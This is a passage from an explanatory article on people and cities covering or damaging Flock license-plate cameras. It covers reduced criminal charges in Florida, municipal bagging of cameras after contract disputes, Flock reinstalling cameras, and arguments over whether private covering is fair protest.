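In mid-September, an assistant state attorney filed much lighter charges against the Oviedo man (Koebler, 2026, *Charges Against Man Who Destroyed 3D-Printed ‘Decoy’ Flock Camera Drastically Reduced*). Both remaining charges are second-degree misdemeanors, the lowest grade in Florida, which carries up to 60 days in jail, compared with up to five years in prison for a third-degree felony.

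| Felony charge at arrest | September filing |
|---|---|
| Criminal mischief, more than $1,000 in damage | Criminal mischief, $200 or less in damage |
| Grand theft, property worth $750 to $5,000 | Petty theft, less than $750 |
| Damaging computer or electronic equipment | No such charge |

The prosecutor reduced the charges, though TechSpot credited the reduction to "an attack of common sense" by Florida police. Police choose the charges for an arrest, and prosecutors then decide which ones they can prove. No report of a plea, trial or dismissal has appeared since, so the man's case may still be open.

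The reduction shows how much the charge depends on the loss amount. The man's guess about the price may help prove his intent, but it doesn't raise the plastic's value to $1,000, the felony threshold for criminal mischief. Even a real camera, at $800, would have fallen short of that threshold unless prosecutors added installation or other costs, though it would have met the $750 threshold for grand theft.

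Estimates of a camera's value also vary enough to change the criminal charge. Coleman told FOX 35 Orlando that real cameras cost "thousands of dollars" to replace or repair, but his department's arrest report gives a figure of $800 plus installation. An Orlando Sentinel (2024) article estimates $4,300 each for cameras leased by Seminole County, where Oviedo is. *This Town Had $24,000 Worth Of Flock Cameras Disappear Overnight* (Roepel, 2026) puts the loss of eight cameras in Winona at $3,000 each. Some of these figures may include poles, solar panels or labor.

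Putting a Flock Sock on a camera without harming it would give a prosecutor even less damage to count than the broken decoy did. Oviedo's lease costs $3,200 a year per camera, or about $9 a day. Even if a court counted lost service as damage, which is doubtful in Florida, the camera would have to stay covered for more than three weeks before the loss passed $200. The cost of sending a crew to remove the cover would probably matter more.

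The computer charge had the most serious implications for people who only block a lens. Prosecutors had an obvious reason to drop it in this case, since an empty plastic shell isn't a computer, but they might still bring it against someone who blocks a real camera.

### Clean it off, or make an arrest

St. Petersburg responded much more calmly to the camera that somebody painted gold. Spokesman Ken Knight said police would probably just remove the paint, and told WUSF that he couldn't say whether the department would protect its cameras better, calling that "a policy question". Police Chief Anthony Holloway had already published a long explanation of how the department used its cameras, partly to answer what he called misinformation on social media.

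Knight treated the paint mainly as a maintenance problem, though the plan to clean the camera doesn't rule out charges against whoever painted it. A Flock Sock would be easier to deal with than paint if it came off as promised.

The sheriff's office in Okaloosa County, in the Florida Panhandle, took a harder line over damage to its Flock cameras, all of which it had switched off on September 1 after the state revoked permits for plate readers along state roads. Deputies later arrested a man on a charge of felony criminal mischief over damage to a camera in Destin, and a warrant was pending against a second person for damage to another camera. Get The Coast's *Man arrested after Flock camera damaged in Destin* quotes Sheriff Eric Aden as saying that people may speak out against the technology but may not "destroy someone else's property".

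Aden is right that property doesn't lose its legal protection when somebody turns it off. The arrest doesn't test that point, though, because the camera was damaged on August 16, when it was presumably still working. The office also warned that destroying a camera is a felony, but in Florida that usually depends on how large the loss is.

A removable cover on a deactivated camera, by contrast, would not block any pictures or deprive police of leads. If it also left the camera undamaged, a prosecutor would probably struggle to identify any harm beyond the trouble of taking it off.

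### Where Flock draws the line on protest

Walsh quotes Flock spokeswoman Terlecki as saying that opponents may speak out but that "criminal acts should never be part of that process". A company spokesperson gave 404 Media almost the same statement. Flock has publicly objected mainly to crime and damage, so it's unclear what the company thinks of someone who holds up a sign or uses a cover that leaves no mark.

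Langley told Anderson that people with concerns should go to their city council. Police in Kent County, Michigan, gave similar advice after someone smashed a camera there. Captain Joel Roon recommended "appropriate channels" such as township meetings, according to GRIID (2026), a local activist site. GRIID replied that two groups had already been demanding since February 2025 that the county not share Flock images with immigration authorities.

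But going to the council has sometimes worked quickly, while the man with the pruning shears broke, at most, a piece of plastic that wasn't being used for surveillance. Sladek said Oviedo began to reconsider its contract because one resident came in person to raise concerns. The council agreed to end it on August 31, less than a month later.

### Has a blocked camera ever cost police a case?

Flock's strongest argument is that blocking a camera can hurt people outside the dispute. Terlecki said that when a camera goes offline, an alert about an abducted child, a missing person or a violent suspect "may never reach the officers who need it". Walsh, who reported her statement, gives no example, and no documented case has come to light.

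It may have happened without police noticing, because a missed alert looks the same to them as no wanted car driving past. They would usually have to reconstruct a suspect's route afterward to discover that a blocked camera had been on it. They may not know at the time that a camera is down, as in Winona.

Coleman said Oviedo's cameras had helped officers find a woman in a mental health crisis and stop her from taking her own life. If somebody had covered the right camera that day, officers might have reached her too late. Yet when the council ended the contract, he said losing the cameras was "not going to be a huge shift", according to Central Florida Public Media's *Lake County joins Central Florida trend, rejecting Flock cameras* (2026). The city had used them for only about six months, so a department that had relied on them for years might feel the loss more.

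Flock claims its cameras helped with 20,000 stolen cars and 1,000 missing people in July 2026. Spread across 120,000 cameras, that is about one stolen car per camera every six months and one missing person every ten years. As a rough estimate, covering an average camera for a day would therefore have about a 1 in 180 chance of affecting the search for a stolen car, and about a 1 in 3,600 chance for a missing person.

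The real odds could be higher or lower. A camera on the main road into town matters more than one on a quiet street, and several cameras may contribute to the same find. But another camera may catch a car that the covered one missed. The risk from one person covering one camera is small, but if people covered a thousand cameras for a week, the same arithmetic gives about 38 stolen cars and two missing people.

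Critics also question how accurate the alerts are. Anderson cites a 2024 analysis by a California police department, which found that Flock had misread the plate in 71 percent of the alerts it sent. Because very few passing cars are stolen, the cameras can produce more false alerts than real ones even if they misread only a small share of plates. Some of those false alerts would have sent officers after the wrong car. The result comes from one department, and Flock has changed its software since.

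Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project makes a more basic objection. She told Anderson that the Constitution restricts police from intruding on people's daily lives, even if those people have done nothing wrong. On this view, protecting privacy means losing some leads, as it does when police need a warrant to enter a house. This is a serious argument for limiting the cameras by law, but a weaker defense of covering one, because the person with the pole can't know who will drive past that night.

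### Who pays, and who presses charges?

Flock's optional protection plan covers damage from vandalism, storms, car crashes and construction, but the company's page about the plan doesn't list a price. Without the plan, a city may have to pay, as Faribault expected to. Winona police decided not to replace their stolen cameras, according to a headline on FOX 4's site.

The company promotes the plan as an answer to "recent incidents" but says deliberate damage is "relatively uncommon". Both can be true, since damage that is rare across the network can still be a serious expense for the towns where it happens. Flock also denies a rumor that the cameras contain valuable precious metals. The denial may be aimed more at thieves than at protesters. In Winona, a police sergeant said selling the parts for cash was one possible motive.

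Flock says that it works directly with police to investigate damaged or stolen cameras, and that people have been arrested and prosecuted. It has not published a rule on when it asks for charges or seeks repayment from an offender. Prosecutors make the final decision on criminal charges, and Flock has not said whether it would want them to charge someone whose cover came off without leaving a mark.

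## Why have some cities covered the cameras themselves?

Most cities that covered their own Flock cameras had decided to stop using them but couldn't get them taken down quickly. Dayton, Ohio, put black trash bags over its cameras in spring 2026, after police found that outside agencies had run thousands of immigration-related searches on the city's data. Evanston, Illinois, covered cameras that Flock had removed and then put back up. A bag blocks the lens much as a Flock Sock would, but the officials who order it answer to the public and have a contract for the camera. Covering a camera doesn't end that contract. By about the end of August 2026, one advocacy group had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. There is no known evidence that covering a camera, officially or privately, led to a later vote against the company.

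### What went wrong in Dayton

Dayton had rules meant to prevent this kind of problem. Under a 2021 ordinance, police who want new surveillance technology must give the city commission a usage policy and an impact report, and the city must hold a public hearing. The commission approved the plate readers three to two in July 2022. Melissa Bertolo of the Coalition on Public Protection, a local group, says residents warned at the time that the safeguards weren't in place.

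They were right, according to WYSU's *Dayton suspends automated license plate readers after 'egregious' data sharing violations* (2026). A police commander who has since left never set up the limits on who could see the data. Nobody documented that outside agencies wouldn't use the data for immigration enforcement, or told the commission which agencies had access. A new major noticed in October 2025 that the sharing was wider than expected. Police cut off agencies outside Ohio that November, ended all sharing in April 2026 and suspended the fixed cameras on May 1.

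By then, other agencies had made 7,100 search requests that cited immigration. One search can cover many cities' cameras at once, so the agencies didn't necessarily track 7,100 people in Dayton. Police Chief Kamran Afzal said the department couldn't confirm whether any agency had acted on Dayton's data. He blamed the police, not Flock, calling it "an us issue".

The city set aside $30,000 for an audit of the camera logs. Residents at a public meeting demanded the audit data, the removal of the cameras and an end to the contract, WHIO reported.

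### Why bag a camera that is already off?

Deputy City Manager Joe Parlette told the commission in May that workers would cover the cameras until the city could remove them. *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the city said the cameras were already inactive and the bags were meant to reassure residents. But 404 Media's *Cities Are Covering Flock Cameras With Trash Bags* reported that police weren't sure the cameras were off and the city didn't seem to know whether it was allowed to take them down.

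Both accounts may be partly true. Officials could have believed the cameras were off without being able to prove it. Residents can't tell from the sidewalk whether a camera is recording, but they can see whether it has a bag over it.

Even the number of cameras is uncertain. Rogelberg gives 72, while WHIO says Dayton shut down 37. The lower figure may leave out the 35 new cameras the city approved spending on in 2024, which would account for the difference.

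Dayton still hadn't decided what to do with the program in November. A city commissioner said on November 11 that the city had hired an outside law firm to investigate the misuse, according to WHIO's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026).

### The cameras that came back

Evanston had stopped using Flock months earlier, after the Illinois secretary of state found that Flock had let US Customs and Border Protection access cameras in the state. City of Evanston (2025) announced on August 26, 2025, that it had deactivated all 19 of its cameras and notified Flock that the contract would end on September 26.

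Flock took down 15 of the 18 stationary cameras by September 8, then reinstalled all of them later that month, apparently without the city's permission. Evanston RoundTable's *City covers Flock cameras while waiting for removal* reports that the city sent Flock a cease-and-desist order and that the company didn't answer the paper's question about why it had reinstalled the cameras. City workers then covered them with plastic sheeting so they couldn't photograph plates.

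Flock has also put cameras back in Grass Valley, California, after police there ended their contract. TechRadar's *Flock’s controversial cameras were removed from this Californian city over privacy concerns* says that one of the company's automated systems allegedly caused the error. This is plausible, since such a system could mistake a canceled camera for a missing one, but the reinstallation would still be just as alarming to a town that had just voted to remove the cameras.

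### Why cities don't just take them down

After the council in Verona, Wisconsin, voted to stop using its three cameras, Flock told city employees not to remove them, according to emails. The emails also show that a Flock employee wasn't sure whether the company could disable the cameras remotely. 404 Media's *Flock ‘Objects to Our Removing Their Equipment’* describes a work order that scheduled them for maintenance instead of removal. Mayor Luke Diaz said staff read the contract and felt most comfortable "just covering them". Flock later took the cameras away.

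A Flock spokesperson blamed the confusion on Verona letting its contract expire instead of canceling it early. That may explain how the wrong order got into the system, but not why the city's repeated requests failed to correct it.

Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rogelberg that cities are in a "contractual trap" because they signed without realizing they had no legal or technical way to make Flock shut the cameras down. Prepayment can also make leaving harder. Columbia Heights, Minnesota, had prepaid $45,000 when it stopped using its cameras and bagged the fixed ones, and a council member said Flock refused a refund, according to Northeaster's *Heights cancels contract with Flock*.

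The police chief in Plymouth, Minnesota, told staff to unplug the cameras after Flock failed to respond to the city's cancellation notice, according to an article by The Drive quoted in Slashdot's *Flock Reinstalled Its Cameras After Another City Canceled Its Contract* (2026).

By October 2026, covering cameras with bags had become common enough that *Flock Cameras Are Being Covered With Garbage Bags* (Hughes, 2026) reported it as something cities do when they can't take the cameras down themselves. Not all of these cities had canceled their contracts with Flock.

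| City | Covered | Decision behind the cover | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston, Illinois | September 2025 | City had ended the contract | Contract over |
| Verona, Wisconsin | By February 2026 | Council had voted not to renew | Flock removed the cameras |
| Dayton, Ohio | Spring 2026 | City had suspended the program | Undecided in November 2026 |
| Columbus, Ohio | September 2026 | Mayor had paused police use | Contract due to expire in December 2026 |
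| Lebanon, Ohio | September 2026 | Council had paused the program | Bagged and still under contract in October 2026 |
| Excelsior Springs, Missouri | October 2026 | Council had voted to end the contract | Contract ending |

Workers in Excelsior Springs bagged all 15 cameras the day after a unanimous vote, Schwentker reported in *‘I’m glad they are coming down’* (2026). Columbus began covering its 65 leased cameras one day after the mayor paused their use over an officer's suspicious searches, according to WYSU's *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras* (2026).

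Lebanon bagged its cameras to put off deciding whether to end its Flock contract. WCPO's *Lebanon Flock cameras to be covered with bags* reports that a motion to end the contract failed four to three, and that the council then agreed to a pause and asked its lawyers whether the city could leave without paying a large fee. Halloran's *Lebanon keeps Flock cameras bagged, opts against terminating contract* (2026) reports that in October the city chose to keep the bags on and keep talking.

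### What makes an official cover different

The clearest difference between an official bag and a private one, which may look identical from the road, is whether the police still want to use the camera. Dayton blocked cameras that its own police had already stopped using. A resident who covers a working camera deprives the police of its use, and a prosecutor would stress this under a tampering law like Arizona's.

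The city doesn't have full authority over the cameras, because it may only lease them. Verona's emails show that Flock can object when a city tries to remove a camera. Covering it is more cautious, since the camera stays where Flock put it. If Flock objected to the bag as well, the dispute would probably be about the contract. A resident who covered a camera would have no contract with Flock, so the dispute could easily become a criminal case.

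Officials also have to explain their decisions. Residents could question Dayton's leaders at a commission meeting, and 404 Media got Verona's emails through a public records request. The mayor of Columbus decided on the pause there without a council vote, but voters know whom to blame if they dislike it. If an anonymous person covers a camera with a Flock Sock, nobody can ask them why, or ask them to remove it when a child goes missing.

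A city should also know which cameras are its own. Columbus did not cover dozens of cameras that belong to Ohio State University, the state transportation department and other local governments. A private person with a pole could easily cover the wrong one.

### Decisions that go further than a bag

Florida's order affected far more cameras than any city's bagging did. On August 31, 2026, the state's transportation department revoked the permits for plate readers beside state highways and gave police agencies 30 days to remove them, according to Police1's *Fla. bans ALPRs installed by local law enforcement from all state roads* (2026). ABC News' *Florida to remove all Flock cameras from state highway roads* (2026) reported that the department cited an increase in reports of misuse. Governor Ron DeSantis had criticized the readers a few days earlier.

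The order applies to other makes as well as Flock, but not to license-plate readers on city or county streets. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) describes how several Florida sheriffs went further and stopped using Flock altogether. Oviedo's council voted to end its program on the day of the state order.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Local contracts stayed in place, but El Paso and several smaller places have since ended theirs. In Arizona, the Pinal County sheriff decided not to renew with Flock, and Chandler stopped using 40 cameras.

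Los Angeles police announced in July that they wouldn't renew their Flock contract, mainly because of its terms on who owns the data. A city audit had also alleged that in two months the department investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. But the department was still negotiating with the company in September, so it may return to Flock. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to shut off its cameras, according to *San Diego Ends Flock Contract* (2026), a page on the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

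The most widely quoted count comes from Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) gives the group's total as 214 cities and counties since 2021, including 90 in August 2026. That figure is out of date, since San Diego and Excelsior Springs have voted since then, but no later total has appeared in press reports.

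"Dropped" here can mean suspended or not renewed as well as terminated. Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* includes all three and dates each by the vote or announcement, not by when the cameras stopped operating. A city that has bagged its cameras but still has a contract could therefore be on the list. Even if all 214 had left Flock permanently, they would equal less than 4 percent of the 6,000 municipalities that Flock says it has under contract.

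### Places that kept the cameras

Cleveland nearly ended its Flock contract. A council committee voted in June against extending the $250,000 deal, although police warned that losing the system would be "crippling" to investigations, according to Axios' *Council committee declines to renew Flock contract* (2026). The full council later gave police six more months with 100 cameras, Signal Cleveland reported. The short extension gives police time to show that tighter rules work, but it also delays the debate over the cameras.

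Akron, Ohio, kept its cameras but removed them from nationwide searches by out-of-state police (Barr, 2026, *Akron removes its Flock cameras from nationwide searches*). This addresses the sharing that caused the trouble in Dayton, but it wouldn't stop a local officer from looking up an ex-wife.

In Oxford, Ohio, the police review board recommended keeping the cameras, but residents worried about what other departments would do with the data, and the city council voted six to one to end the Flock contract. Council member Bracken, who cast the only opposing vote, accepted those concerns but thought misuse was less likely to hurt people than "losing the benefit of deterring crime", according to WYSU's *Oxford terminates Flock contract while other Butler County residents protest* (2026). Nobody has good figures for either risk, so both Bracken's judgment and the majority's are hard to refute.

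### Is private covering a fair form of protest?

Supporters of private covering can point out that it draws attention to cameras most drivers never notice. Gunn's sign made national news without damaging anything, and a cover that comes off cleanly does far less harm than sawing down a camera. They can also say that the official process doesn't always work. In Dayton, residents predicted at the public hearing what would go wrong, and the city failed to follow its own rules for years.

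The main objection to private individuals covering the cameras is that they override a decision other people had a say in. Cleveland's council heard from both sides and voted to keep its cameras for six months. Someone who covers one of them lets the losing side veto that vote, and a resident who wanted the cameras cannot appeal. The cover might also fall into traffic or block an important alert.

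This objection is weaker where a city has voted to stop but the camera is still up, as in Verona. A resident who covered that camera would be carrying out the council's decision. But asking the city to do it would still be safer, as a resident of Staunton, Virginia, did when six canceled cameras stayed up past their removal date. Augusta Free Press' *Staunton police* reported that they came down a few days late.

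For a camera still in use, the objection to covering seems stronger than the case for it. Gunn's method draws attention without leaving anything on the camera, and residents in hundreds of places have won the vote.

### Has covering ever changed a vote?

No official, council record or study is known to credit a cover with changing a decision about Flock. Evanston, Verona and Excelsior Springs had each decided to leave Flock before covering the cameras, so the covers can't have caused those decisions. In Dayton and Lebanon the covers came first, but neither city was known to have ended its contract by the latest reports.

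The evidence on private interference is no better. Thieves took cameras in Oviedo shortly before the council turned against Flock, but Mayor Sladek credited a resident who raised concerns in person. This doesn't rule out that the thefts influenced the council, since politicians would be reluctant to admit it.

It is especially hard to tell what caused the surge in cancellations in August 2026. That month, police stalking cases were in the news, DeFlock was holding its week of action, and two Republican governors were turning against the cameras. The Flock Sock also appeared that month, but nothing suggests that it changed any votes.
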